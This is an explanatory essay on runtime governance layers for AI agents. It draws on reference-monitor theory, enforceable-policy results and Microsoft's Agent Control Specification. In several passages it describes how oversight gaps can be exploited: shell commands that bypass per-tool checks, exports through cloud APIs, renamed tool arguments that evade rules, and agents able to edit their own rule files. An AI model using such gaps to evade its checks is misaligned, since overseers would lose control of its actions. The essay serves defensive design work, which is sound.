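# Can a governance layer oversee an AI agent independently of the environment it runs in?

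## What does it mean for oversight to be independent of the environment?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, taking actions through software and using the results to decide what to do next. It can read files, run commands, call online services and send messages. A governance layer is a separate component that checks each action against rules and returns a verdict: allow, deny, hold, or escalate to a person. Organisations run agents in many kinds of software, so a single layer that covered all of them would be convenient. Whether that is possible depends on what the layer needs from the software around it.

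### From model output to effect

A language model on its own only produces text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter test with four conditions. A harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation. It must also give the model tools, manage what text reaches the model, and include at least one control that does not rely on the model following instructions.

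Suppose an employee asks an office agent to tell a client that a meeting has moved. The harness passes the request to the model, along with a description of the available tools. The model's reply includes a short structured passage that names a messaging tool, a recipient and the text to send. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The harness then turns the passage into an operation. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, calls the part that does this the action interface. Its operations include function calls, shell commands, file operations and API calls (requests from one program to another). The tool's code runs, often with the employee's own credentials, and sends the message to a mail server. When the server forwards it, the action has had an effect, meaning a change outside the agent. The harness passes the server's response back to the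 model, and the loop continues.

The execution environment is everything in which the agent's actions take effect: the harness, the operating system, the network, connected services and, for some agents, a physical machine. Macedo separates the harness from the external environment on which the agent works. For a governance layer, both belong to the environment because the layer can depend on either. The harness and the external environment don't have to share a computer. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a managed service in which the harness runs apart from the sandbox (an isolated compartment) where code executes, and an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result connects the two.

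A layer can attach to this path at more than one point. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the harness submits each proposed action to a central component for a decision. The decision then goes to separate enforcement mechanisms for the network, identity, the endpoint and data, and each reports its actions to a common audit record. Many designs use a single point, and the choice of point largely determines what information the layer has and what it can do.

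### One rule in three environments

The office agent may read a customer list and send messages, but the list must not leave the company. Each permission is harmless alone, so the rule has to govern the combination. In computer security, this kind of rule is called confinement. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines it as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that the program cannot release it.

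In the first environment, the harness offers a fixed set of named tools, one for reading customer records and one for sending messages. Each call has a name and labelled arguments, so a check can read the recipient's address directly. In June 2026 Microsoft published a similar example for its Agent Control Specification (ACS), a portable format for agent rules. In it, a policy stops an email agent from writing to outside recipients by denying any call to the email tool with an external recipient. The customer-list rule is harder to apply because the company wants its agent to write to clients, and a note about a moved meeting reveals nothing confidential. The layer therefore has to know whether the agent has read the list and whether the message contains any of it. Microsoft describes a parallel case, in which a credential for the chat service Slack is fine for posting a meeting summary but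 becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

The second environment is a command shell, where the agent types commands as a programmer would. Sending a message is no longer a distinct kind of event. The agent could copy the list to a new file, compress it and upload it with a general-purpose transfer program, and the final command would not have to mention customers. A check inside the message tool would miss this sequence. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found this weakness in thirteen experiments on three widely used coding agents. Access checks were in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused could go through the shell instead. The experiments show whether a boundary holds, but not how often an attacker would get across it.

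In the third environment, the list sits in a hosted customer database, and the agent works through the provider's API. One request might create a sharing link or start an export to an outside account, and the data would then travel from the provider's servers to the outsider without crossing the company's network. A monitor on the agent's machine could at best catch the request. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) places the check at the cloud control plane, the interface through which clients change cloud resources. The agent holds no standing privileges there, and every path that changes a resource accepts only the broker's credentials.

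### Six ways to depend on an environment

The same rule needs different things in each setting. Six dependences cover them.

| Dependence | What the layer needs from the environment | In the office example |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A place to run, or an adapter that translates local events into the layer's vocabulary | The check is a callback for one agent framework, and the company's second framework has no such callback. |
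| Observation | The events and context on which the layer decides | The layer learns that the agent opened the customer list only if the harness reports it. |
| Meaning | A way to interpret what it observes | A monitor records 40 kilobytes going to an unknown address and has to work out whether they contain the list. |
| Control | The power to act on a verdict | The layer returns "deny", and the message stays unsent only if the harness complies. |
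| Trust | Grounds for believing the evidence | The log shows no upload, but the machine that wrote it may have been running altered software. |
| Organisation | People who install, configure and maintain the layer | The sales department runs both the agent and the layer, and wants the export to go through. |

A layer can remove one of these dependences and keep the others. Microsoft presents the ACS rule file as independent of the agent framework, the runtime and the policy engine, and the same file gives the same verdict in a Python program and a Node one. That removes much of the dependence on code. However, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* also describes the ACS component as stateless. At each check, the host program submits a complete snapshot of the agent's current state and enforces the verdict it receives. The layer therefore still depends on the harness for observation and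 control. For example, if the snapshot omits the fact that the agent read the customer list an hour ago, the policy cannot recover it.

*Kairos* (2026) makes nearly the opposite tradeoff. Its monitor sits on the host computer at the input and output layer and works with an unmodified agent, so it needs no cooperation from the harness. But it needs an isolation layer underneath that can hold pending changes, and it has to interpret events without access to the agent's context. Both systems could fairly be called independent, but in senses that have little in common, so a claim of independence needs to specify what the system is independent of, such as the framework's code or the harness's reports.

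### The reference monitor

Computer security specialists had to decide what makes a check dependable long before language models existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report to the United States Air Force, addressed computers shared by people with different security clearances. The threat it considered was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs. An agent with a shell is in a comparable position, whether or not it is malicious.

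Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of authorised uses. A table can represent the list, with users and programs as rows, the things they might use as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "execute" in the cells. The report sets three requirements for the mechanism:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
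2. It must always run, with no access that skips it.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and testing whose completeness someone can assure.

The report applies these requirements to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring. But to read or write external data, the program called the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, and this broke the second requirement. If the supervisor is counted as part of the checking mechanism, the design fails the third requirement, because the supervisor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to satisfy it. A harness that checks its message tool but not its shell also fails the second requirement.

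Saltzer and Schroeder turned the second requirement into a general design principle called complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The principle also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Reusing remembered decisions is suspect, because the system must update them whenever authority changes. In the office example, permission granted at nine o'clock to write to an outside address should not still apply at five past nine if the agent opened the customer list in between.

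Anderson noted that if the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. The set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold is called the trusted computing base. Under ACS, the trusted computing base for the customer-list rule includes the harness, since a faulty harness could send an incomplete snapshot or ignore a denial. For *Kairos*, it includes the host's operating system and the isolation layer. The *Kairos* paper states that the monitor always runs because it sits on all channels, and that its small size and resistance to tampering are assumptions of the threat model.

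Current practice does badly against Anderson's requirements. Li and colleagues searched today's agents for counterparts to 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged 11 of the counterparts to be equivalent and 65 to be missing. Rules in the agent's prompt, where many organisations begin, met none of Anderson's criteria.

The reference monitor also has limits. Anderson assumed that the system could identify its users, that its hardware worked, and that other measures protected the building and the communication lines. A table of permissions has no natural place for the office rule, because the agent may read the list and send messages, but may not pass information from the list into the messages. A monitor could enforce such a rule only by tracking what the agent has already read.

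### Watching and stopping

A component that enforces a rule must reach its verdict before an action takes effect and be able to prevent that effect, while one that only watches the agent may learn of a violation only after it has happened. Both produce a list of actions with a judgment beside each one, so their records can look identical.

How much this matters depends on whether the effect can be undone. *Kairos* separates changes to the computer's own state from effects on outside parties. The monitor can let the agent write to a staging area and discard the changes later, and from outside it is as if the agent had never proposed them. When violations are rare, validating at this final step also adds less overhead than holding each proposal for approval. A message to an outside party cannot be undone once sent, so the monitor has to hold it first. The agent can continue in the meantime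 unless it needs a reply, in which case it waits. If the monitor then refuses the message, it must tell the agent, because it cannot rewind an agent whose context it cannot reach, and an uninformed agent would continue as if the recipient had received the message.

For the customer list, a check after the fact comes too late to prevent a breach of the rule, but it may still be worth having. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed recording a compromise as a substitute for preventing it. Their example was a tactical plan, which its owners can replace if they know it has leaked. They doubted that recording compromises would work well in computers, where a clever attacker can also erase the record. A company cannot replace its customers after a leak, but it can warn them.

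Some designs both check actions before they run and record the decisions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentBound, which evaluates an action directly before execution and then issues a receipt signed by the agent and the governance service. Evaluating before execution gives the layer a chance to stop the action. The receipt provides evidence of the decision and lets an auditor replay it later.

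### The case for distance, and the worry about it

One reason to want a separate layer is that an agent should not be able to alter its own check, which follows from Anderson's first requirement. Li and colleagues point out that a model's output runs by default with the user's full authority, whether it originated in the user's request or in a document the agent read. So if the rules sit in a file that the user can edit, the agent can probably edit it too. AgentBound therefore treats the whole agent runtime as untrusted. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which includes ACS, because its policy engine shares a process with the agents it governs. They are arguing for their own design, but they also quote Microsoft's documentation as saying that the toolkit offers application-level governance and no operating-system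 kernel-level isolation.

The other reason is administrative. Organisations use several agent frameworks at once, and each has its own hooks for adding checks. Microsoft reports that organisations therefore have to rewrite the same policy for every framework, and that their security teams have no single place to write or audit controls. A company with four frameworks has to keep four versions of the customer-list rule consistent.

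The opposing worry is that a layer farther from the agent has less context for interpreting what the agent does. Saltzer et al. made a classic form of this argument about communication networks in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They held that some functions can be complete and correct only with the knowledge and help of the application at the end points, so the network cannot provide them by itself. Zou and colleagues find the same difficulty in agents. A monitor of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) records an ordinary file write even when the agent is writing content from a poisoned memory entry. Similarly, when an agent hands a task to a second agent with greater powers, the operating system records ordinary communication between programs.

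This problem can arise for the office agent even without an attacker. Suppose an employee types the names of twelve clients and asks the agent to send them to a restaurant as a guest list. The harness has access to the conversation, which shows that the employee supplied the names. A monitor at the network's edge is well out of the agent's reach, but it has access only to an outgoing message with twelve names that match the customer list, and it may not be able to read the message if the connection is encrypted.

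## What must an outside monitor be able to see and stop?

A monitor at the network's edge can't judge the restaurant guest list correctly, because from there the harmless message looks the same as a leak. Computer scientists have studied this kind of limit since before language models existed. They describe a monitor by the events it observes and the responses it can make, then work out which rules it can enforce. Their results cover programs in general, including an agent running in its harness.

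### Rules whose violation shows

A trace is the sequence of events that a monitor observes, in the order they happen. A short trace for the office agent might consist of reading the customer list, drafting a note, and sending the note to an outside address. Computer scientists call a rule a property if it permits or forbids each trace without regard to other traces. They distinguish safety properties from liveness properties.

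A safety property prohibits something bad. Any trace that breaks it does so within finitely many events, and no later event can repair the violation. "Never send anything to an outside address after reading the customer list" is a safety property. The trace above breaks it at the third event, and the agent can't unsend the note. More exactly, a property is a safety property if every trace that violates it begins with a finite sequence of events that makes every possible continuation a violation too.

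A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. "Every client who writes gets a reply" is a liveness property because it sets no deadline. After a week of silence the agent may still reply on the eighth day, so no finite trace proves a violation. A property is a liveness property exactly when every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies it. Adding a two-day deadline to the reply rule makes it a safety property, because the violation is complete once two days pass without a reply.

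### What a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that observe a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would break the rule. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Such a monitor can remember every earlier step of the run, but it has no information about the program's future steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

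Three constraints follow:

1. The monitor judges only the run in front of it, so the rule has to be a property.
2. The monitor must reject a partial trace that breaks the rule even if a later step would have mended it, because the program might stop before reaching that step.
3. Any rejection must come after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three constraints is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. Schneider's example is a service provider who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the provider deliver, and a provider who stops hasn't broken that rule. Similarly, a monitor that can only halt the office agent can't make it reply to a client.

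Schneider specified safety properties with security automata, which are simple machines that change state as events arrive. One of his examples, which is close to the office rule, forbids sending a message after the program has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that means "no file read yet" and stays there until the program reads a file. It then moves to a second state, which allows every event except a send. If the program tries to send in that state, the automaton has no move available, so the monitor halts the program.

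This automaton needs one bit of memory, which under ACS the harness has to keep and include in every snapshot.

The automaton is also stricter than the company wants. After reading the list, the agent can't even tell a client that a meeting has moved. The company cares whether information from the list reaches an outsider, but Schneider's analysis shows that a rule about information flow is not a property. Suppose the agent proposes Tuesday for a meeting if a certain firm is on the customer list, and Wednesday if it isn't. An outsider who knows the arrangement learns from "Tuesday" that the firm is on the list. The trace doesn't reveal this leak, because the leak depends on what the agent would have proposed in a run that didn't happen.

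Monitors meant to prevent information flow therefore enforce a substitute rule. Schneider notes that the substitute can be stricter, so that it guarantees the intended rule but also forbids some harmless runs. In the extreme case, it forbids every run. A company could also use a looser substitute, such as scanning messages for customers' names, and accept the leaks that the scan misses.

Schneider also showed that several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules together, so a company can split a long policy into small rules and enforce each where its events occur. If all the events for a rule come from one component, the company has to trust only that component to enforce it. But the customer-list rule involves two components, because the read happens in a database and the send happens in a mail system. Something has to carry information about the read from the database to the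 mail system, and the company has to trust that link as well.

### Monitors that can hold and edit actions

Halting an agent is a blunt response. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) treated the monitor as an editor that receives the program's actions and can change the sequence before passing it on. They compared four such monitors.

| Monitor | What it can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
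| Truncation automaton | Halt the program | It stops an agent that tries to send after reading the list. |
| Suppression automaton | Halt, or drop a single action | It drops an unauthenticated login and lets the program go on to an authenticated one. |
| Insertion automaton | Halt, or add actions | It adds the missing step when a cable-car passenger boards without showing a ticket. |
| Edit automaton | Halt, drop and add | It holds back goods that a buyer has taken until the payment arrives, then releases both. |

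How much the extra powers achieve depends on the definition of enforcement. Ligatti and colleagues judge enforcement by soundness, which requires everything the monitor lets through to obey the rule, and transparency, which requires the monitor to preserve the meaning of runs that already obey it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that blocks every action is sound for any rule that permits an agent to do nothing.

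Suppose transparency means that the monitor must pass each acceptable action along before it considers the next one. Then, for a program that may attempt any action in any order, all four monitors enforce exactly the safety properties. The extra power to drop or add actions doesn't help, because a monitor that uses it on a sequence that might still have turned out well has already failed to pass that sequence along unchanged.

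If the monitor may delay actions, as an edit automaton does, it can enforce any property on finite runs. It holds back every action until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases the held actions together. Suppose the company requires a logged reason for every export of customer data, and the agent may write the reason before or after it requests the export. A monitor that can only halt has no good response to a request without a reason. If it lets the export through, the reason may never come, and if it halts the agent, it may stop a run that would have complied. An edit automaton holds the export until the reason arrives, and if the run ends first, the export never happens.

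This method works only if the agent can continue without the result of the held action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) illustrates this limit with an email example quoted from a later paper by Ligatti and co-authors. A monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it, and then decide that the message should never have gone out. An office agent that asks a client for a convenient date needs the reply before it can continue, so a monitor such as *Kairos* has to make the agent wait.

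A monitor can also enforce more rules if it is built with knowledge of the program. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must close every open resource before it exits. A monitor that can only halt the program can't normally enforce this rule, because a run with an open resource violates the rule now but may comply later. If the developers have inserted a closing step at every exit, the monitor can allow the temporary violation because it will always be corrected. A monitor designed to work with any program can't rely on facts like this.

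### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

Schneider noticed that a monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, because a monitor can't stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this difference into the theory by dividing events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones it can only observe. Clock ticks and many administrative acts are only observable. If a manager gives the office agent access to a new folder, the monitor may see the change but be unable to prevent it, though it can still account for the change when it judges the agent's next message.

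They then proved that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. First, every violation must result from a finite sequence of events that ends in a controllable event and that no later event can repair. Second, a computer must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of some permitted trace. Third, a run in which nothing has happened yet must comply with the rule. The first condition is a version of safety that accounts for what the monitor can prevent. The second excludes rules that no algorithm could check.

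Basin and colleagues work through two rules about timing. In both, the monitor can prevent logins, requests and deliveries, but it can only observe clock ticks and failures.

- **No login soon after a failure.** A trace breaks this rule if a login follows a failure with three or fewer ticks in between. Take the trace *failure, tick, tick, login*. The event that completes the violation is the login, which the monitor can refuse. It counts ticks after each failure and blocks logins until enough have passed, so the rule is enforceable.
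- **Delivery soon after a request.** A trace breaks this rule if more than three ticks follow a request without a delivery. The trace *request, tick, tick, tick* is still compliant, because the delivery may come next. If a fourth tick comes first, the rule is broken, and the monitor had no way to stop the tick. It could have refused the request at the start, but then it would also have blocked requests that the system was about to fulfil. The rule is not enforceable.

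In an office, for example, a monitor can enforce "no outside messages for an hour after a security alert" but not "answer every complaint within four hours".

By the same analysis, the customer-list rule can be enforceable in one environment and not in another. Under the version "no outside message after reading the list", the send completes the violation. In a harness with a single messaging tool, the layer can refuse the tool call, so the send is controllable. If the agent works in a shell and the layer detects uploads from a network log after they have happened, the send is only observable, and the layer can't enforce the rule. If the layer controls access to the list, it could refuse every read instead, but that stricter rule would also stop the agent's legitimate work with the list.

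Recovery after a failure can raise the same problem. Basin and colleagues describe a rule under which a system must undo its recent actions in reverse order whenever a failure occurs. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could prevent failures, but a real monitor can't prevent them. A second failure may occur before the undoing is finished, which breaks the rule whatever the monitor does.

If a rule is written as a finite-state automaton, a program can decide whether it is enforceable with a given set of controllable events and, if so, construct the monitor. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so the computation may take a very long time for large automata. For rules that need an unbounded stack of memory, no algorithm can decide the question in every case. An organisation with one rule file and four environments could in principle run this check once for each environment, using that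 environment's list of controllable events, and find out before deployment which rules the layer cannot enforce there.

Khoury and Hallé refine the division by separating the power to block an event from the power to add one. In their scheme, a monitor can block a suppressible event but not add it, and can add an insertable event but not block it. It can do both with a controllable event and neither with an observable one. An example of an insertable event is an extra delay before a request. They class email as suppressible because a monitor can block a message. The paper they quote calls email unsuppressible, but that paper is about pretending to have sent a message, so the two don't conflict.

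They prove that giving a monitor more control over an event never shrinks the set of rules it can enforce. A monitor that can only observe events can enforce only the rule that permits everything. A governance layer that reads logs but can't intervene is in that position, however useful its records are.

### What an adapter has to preserve

These results all assume that the monitor receives the events its rule mentions. But a layer that works across environments usually receives an adapter's translation of those events into a common vocabulary.

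Let *t* be a trace in some environment, up to and including the action that needs a verdict. The adapter is a function *h* that turns *t* into a trace *h(t)* in the common vocabulary. The layer's decision procedure is a function *g* that receives only *h(t)* and returns a verdict, which for simplicity is either allow or deny. Let *r(t)* be the verdict the rule requires, given everything that happened in the environment. The layer is exact if *g(h(t)) = r(t)* for every trace that can occur.

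An exact *g* exists if and only if the adapter never merges two traces that need different verdicts:

> if *h(t₁) = h(t₂)*, then *r(t₁) = r(t₂)*.

If the adapter gives two traces the same translation, *g* receives the same input for both and must return the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them whenever the required verdicts differ. Conversely, if traces with the same translation always require the same verdict, *g* can return that verdict for each translation.

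The guest list fails this condition at the network's edge, because the message is the same whether the employee typed the names or the agent copied them from the customer list. No rule language or classifier inside *g* can tell the two cases apart, because the information that distinguishes them is lost before *g* runs.

Suppose 1,000 events look identical to the layer and 30 of them are forbidden. The layer can allow them all and miss the 30, or deny them all and block 970 legitimate actions. Denying at random only trades one kind of error for the other.

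| Response to the 1,000 events | Forbidden actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 30 | 0 |
| Deny all | 0 | 970 |
| Deny half at random | 15 on average | 485 on average |

A layer that allows everything gives the right verdict 97 per cent of the time but catches no forbidden actions. Denying everything would block 970 legitimate actions to stop 30 forbidden ones, so it is better only if missing a forbidden action does more than about 32 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. The layer could instead escalate all 1,000 events to a person, who would review about 33 for each forbidden one. But the reviewer can do better than *g* only with information that isn't in the translated events, such as the agent's conversation with the employee.

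Now suppose the adapter also reports whether the agent has read the customer list. Of the 1,000 events, 100 follow a read, and 28 of those are forbidden actions. If the layer denies those 100 and allows the rest, it misses 2 forbidden actions and blocks 72 legitimate ones. These numbers are invented. The improvement adds one line to the rule inside *g*, but the rule works only because someone found out how that environment records a read and wrote the code to report it.

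Schneider raised the same difficulty about his own automaton. It enforces "no send after a file read" only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message. Some of those ways may be buried deep in the system, and finding them can take a detailed understanding of the program. For the office agent, the automaton can stay the same in every environment, but the definition of "send" may cover a single messaging tool in one and every program that can open a network connection in another.

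A layer that serves several environments must also meet a stricter condition. If traces from two environments get the same translation, they must need the same verdict. Suppose one storage service has a "share" operation that opens a file to colleagues, while another service's "share" opens it to anyone with the link. If both adapters translate the operation as "share", a rule written for one service will be wrong for the other. Adapter developers have to make sure that each term in the common vocabulary means the same thing in every environment.

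So *g* can be general only because *h* contains the knowledge specific to the environment. An organisation can simplify the adapter by restricting the environment so that every outside effect passes through one gate, but this requires control over the environment. Alternatively, a language model could replace handwritten code for interpreting raw events. The model would then be part of *h*. It might recover much of what low-level events mean, but it couldn't recover distinctions that are missing from the raw events.

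The adapter is also part of the trusted computing base. Schneider makes this point about a filter that saves time by passing only some events to the monitor. A program that corrupts the filter can defeat the monitor without tampering with the monitor itself.

### The same condition in control theory

Engineers who design automatic controllers for factories and networks reached a closely related condition earlier, in supervisory control theory. In this theory, a system produces a sequence of events, and a supervisor tries to keep the sequence within permitted behaviours by disabling some of the events that could come next. Some events are uncontrollable, meaning the supervisor can't disable them, and some are unobservable, meaning it can't detect them.

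In *On Observability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1988), Feng Lin and W. Murray Wonham gave the condition for a supervisor with an incomplete view. If two permitted histories look the same to the supervisor, any event that could follow both must be acceptable after both or neither. They call a set of behaviours that meets this condition observable. A supervisor that achieves exactly the permitted behaviour exists only if that behaviour is observable and controllable, meaning that no event the supervisor cannot prevent can lead from a permitted history to a forbidden one. Controllability corresponds closely to the first condition of Basin and colleagues, and observability to the condition on adapters.

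Lin and Wonham's condition concerns only events that could happen after both histories, so designers can meet it by making an event impossible after one of them. Suppose the company's network cuts the agent off from outside mail as soon as the agent opens the customer list. The supervisor may not be able to tell whether the agent has opened the list, but it no longer needs to. If the agent has opened it, an outside message can't occur, so the supervisor never has to forbid one. The supervisor now depends on the environment to keep enforcing that part of the rule.

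### Does every overseer need a model of what it oversees?

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, seems to settle the question of independence. It presents a well-known result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. If the title is literally true, a governance layer that has no model of its environment can't govern well there.

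The theorem is narrower than its title. A system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. They prove that the simplest of these good regulators always gives the same response to the same state. If a regulator gave different responses in the same state, and these led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response with the more common outcome. If the outcomes were the same, varying the response would add needless complexity. The response is therefore a function of the state, and "model" in the theorem means only this function.

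A layer's response can be a function of the agent's state without carrying any information about that state. If a layer denies every outside message, nothing ever goes out, so the outcome's entropy is zero and no regulator can make it lower. The layer's response is the same in every state, which still makes it a function of the state, so the layer counts as a "model" of the agent. Entropy is also a poor measure of good oversight, because a layer that reliably let the customer list leak would produce an equally predictable outcome.

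In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that a response which depends on the system's state is not what people ordinarily mean by a model. The original theorem doesn't constrain what the regulator holds inside it, and it doesn't cover a regulator that has to infer the state from partial evidence. Wentworth proved a modified version in which the regulator receives data about the system, has to store a summary, and only later learns which goal it must serve. If the possible goals are varied enough, the smallest summary that always allows the best response contains the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the data, which is much closer to a model in the ordinary sense.

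The slogan therefore doesn't show that a governance layer needs a full model of its environment. Under the condition on adapters, a layer enforcing a fixed rule needs only enough information to separate the cases that need different verdicts. A rule against all outside messages requires very little information, while the guest list requires information about where twelve names came from.

Wentworth's version is more relevant to a layer that has to accept new rules over time, because developers choose which details an adapter keeps before they know what later rules will need. An adapter that reports "file read" without the file's name is sufficient for Schneider's automaton. But if the company later writes a rule about one particular file, someone has to change the adapter in every environment.

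## Can the same rules govern agents built on different frameworks?

An agent framework, such as LangChain, CrewAI or Microsoft's Agent Framework, is a library of ready-made parts for building a harness. Each framework has its own way of adding a check, so each needs its own adapter *h*. Many organisations also write a separate decision procedure *g* for each framework. Microsoft's ACS is an attempt to write *g* once. It specifies when a harness requests a verdict and the format of the request and response.

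### Eight points in the agent's loop

ACS names eight points at which the harness, which Microsoft calls the host, submits a snapshot and waits for a verdict.

| Point | When the harness calls ACS | A possible check on the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session starts | Is this the approved configuration? |
| `input` | After a request arrives | Does the request try to override the agent's instructions? |
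| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives its text | Does the text include records that the model's provider may not hold? |
| `post_model_call` | After the model replies, before the harness acts | Does the reply propose a tool that this agent may not use? |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Is the recipient outside the company? |
| `post_tool_call` | Before a tool's result goes back to the agent | Did the tool return the customer list? |
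| `output` | Before the final answer leaves the agent | Does the answer quote the list? |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Is the session's record complete? |

ACS turns each snapshot into a standard policy input with five fields. The first gives the point in the loop. The second, the policy target, holds the item being judged, such as the arguments of a tool call. The third is the snapshot itself, which provides context such as the user's role, earlier tool calls and approvals. The fourth describes the tool and its security labels. The fifth holds annotations, which are findings from classifiers, language models or outside services that ACS consults before it applies the rule.

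A policy engine, a program that applies written rules to structured data, then evaluates the rule. Companies already use policy engines to decide who may call which service. ACS works with two existing rule languages, Rego and Cedar. Microsoft describes the engines behind them as mature, but they don't represent an agent's loop, so ACS determines when to run a check and what information to collect for it.

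The engine returns one of five verdicts. Besides *allow* and *deny*, it can return *warn*, which lets the action proceed with a recorded warning, or *escalate*, which sends the action to an approval system. If there is no approval system, the harness must block the action. *Transform* replaces the policy target with an edited version, for example the agent's message with a password removed.

The original specification and the version in Microsoft's toolkit already differ on the last verdict. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the documentation for the core code, the original attached edits to a verdict as "effects", which the toolkit's version replaces with *transform*. A policy that returns effects would need rewriting to run in the toolkit.

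### One email rule in Python and Node

In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to outsiders. A manifest file names a Rego policy, attaches it to `pre_tool_call` and specifies where in the snapshot to find the tool's name and arguments. When a Python program and a Node program load this manifest and submit the same snapshot of a message to an outside address, both receive *deny*.

Both programs load the same compiled core and evaluate the same policy, so a different result would have meant a bug in the code connecting them to the core. Sharing the core is still useful, because two teams writing the rule separately might interpret it differently.

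Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* includes a complete rule that allows everything by default but denies a call to `send_email` if the address in the argument `to` ends in "@example.net", the tutorial's stand-in for the outside world. The rule also removes tracking tokens from the message body. The accompanying program makes three calls. The first message goes through unchanged, the second goes through without its token, and ACS blocks the third before the sending function runs.

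A second framework's email tool might name the same argument `recipient`. In Rego, a condition that refers to a missing field doesn't hold, so the denial wouldn't apply and the verdict would be the default, *allow*. The message would go out without an error, because the evaluation worked as designed. An outside address in a `cc` field would get through in the same way. A stricter rule could deny every message unless all its recipients are confirmed to be internal, but then the renamed argument would cause harmless mail to be blocked. With either rule, someone has to find out how each framework's tools name their arguments.

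### What moves and what stays behind

The example separates the parts that an organisation can carry between frameworks from those it has to supply again.

| Part | Who supplies it | Does it move unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and manifest | The security team | Yes, if tools have the same names, arguments and meanings |
| Evaluator | The ACS core | Yes |
| Annotations | Classifiers and other services, through the harness's code | Only if every harness uses the same services in the same way |
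| Snapshot | The harness or its adapter | No |
| The call to ACS | The harness or its adapter | No |
| Enforcement of the verdict | The harness or its adapter | No |

Microsoft promises the same verdict for the same manifest, snapshot, mode and annotation results. Its conformance tests check that the .NET and Rust versions return identical verdicts on identical snapshots. These tests cover *g*, but they don't show that two harnesses would produce equivalent snapshots from equivalent behaviour, which depends on *h*.

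Testing that would require running the same task in two frameworks, with the same reads and messages, and comparing the snapshots at each point. Checking that every adapter fills in the required fields wouldn't be enough, because the adapters could fill them with different facts. For example, one harness might include all earlier tool calls while another includes only the latest ten. Both snapshots would be valid, but a rule about something the agent did twenty calls ago would work only in the first. Microsoft lists 152 tests for a separate contract covering framework adapters and gives no test count for ACS itself.

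The same verdict can also have different results. The IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a draft in progress, notes that the component responsible for enforcing a verdict may apply it, refuse it or fail to apply it.

### Attaching to each framework

ACS belongs to the Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT), an open-source project that Microsoft released in April 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* explains that AGT uses the extension points each framework already has. In LangChain these are callback handlers, functions the framework runs when certain events occur. CrewAI has decorators that wrap a task, Google's Agent Development Kit has plugins, and Microsoft's Agent Framework has a chain of middleware that calls pass through. So developers can add governance without rewriting their agents.

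The extension points also limit what AGT can check. If a framework offers no hook before a model call, an adapter that relies only on hooks cannot run the ACS check at that point.

The available responses and the default can differ between integrations. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an integration for the Strands framework with a third response besides *allow* and *deny*, called *steer*, which gives the agent guidance instead of simply blocking the call. The integration also denies any call that matches no rule, whereas Microsoft's sample AGT policy allows it. If a developer adds a tool that no rule covers, the agent can use it under Microsoft's sample policy but not under the Strands integration.

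Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes another mismatch. The identifiers AGT assigns to agents begin with `did:mesh` in Python and .NET but with `did:agentmesh` in TypeScript, Rust and Go, so a rule that matches only one prefix misses agents with the other. Microsoft planned to use a single prefix in version 4.0.

ACS is meant to replace such variations with one policy format. Microsoft's documentation describes it as the policy layer of AGT 5.0, still in public preview, with a manifest format at version 0.3.1-beta. Interfaces may change before the general release.

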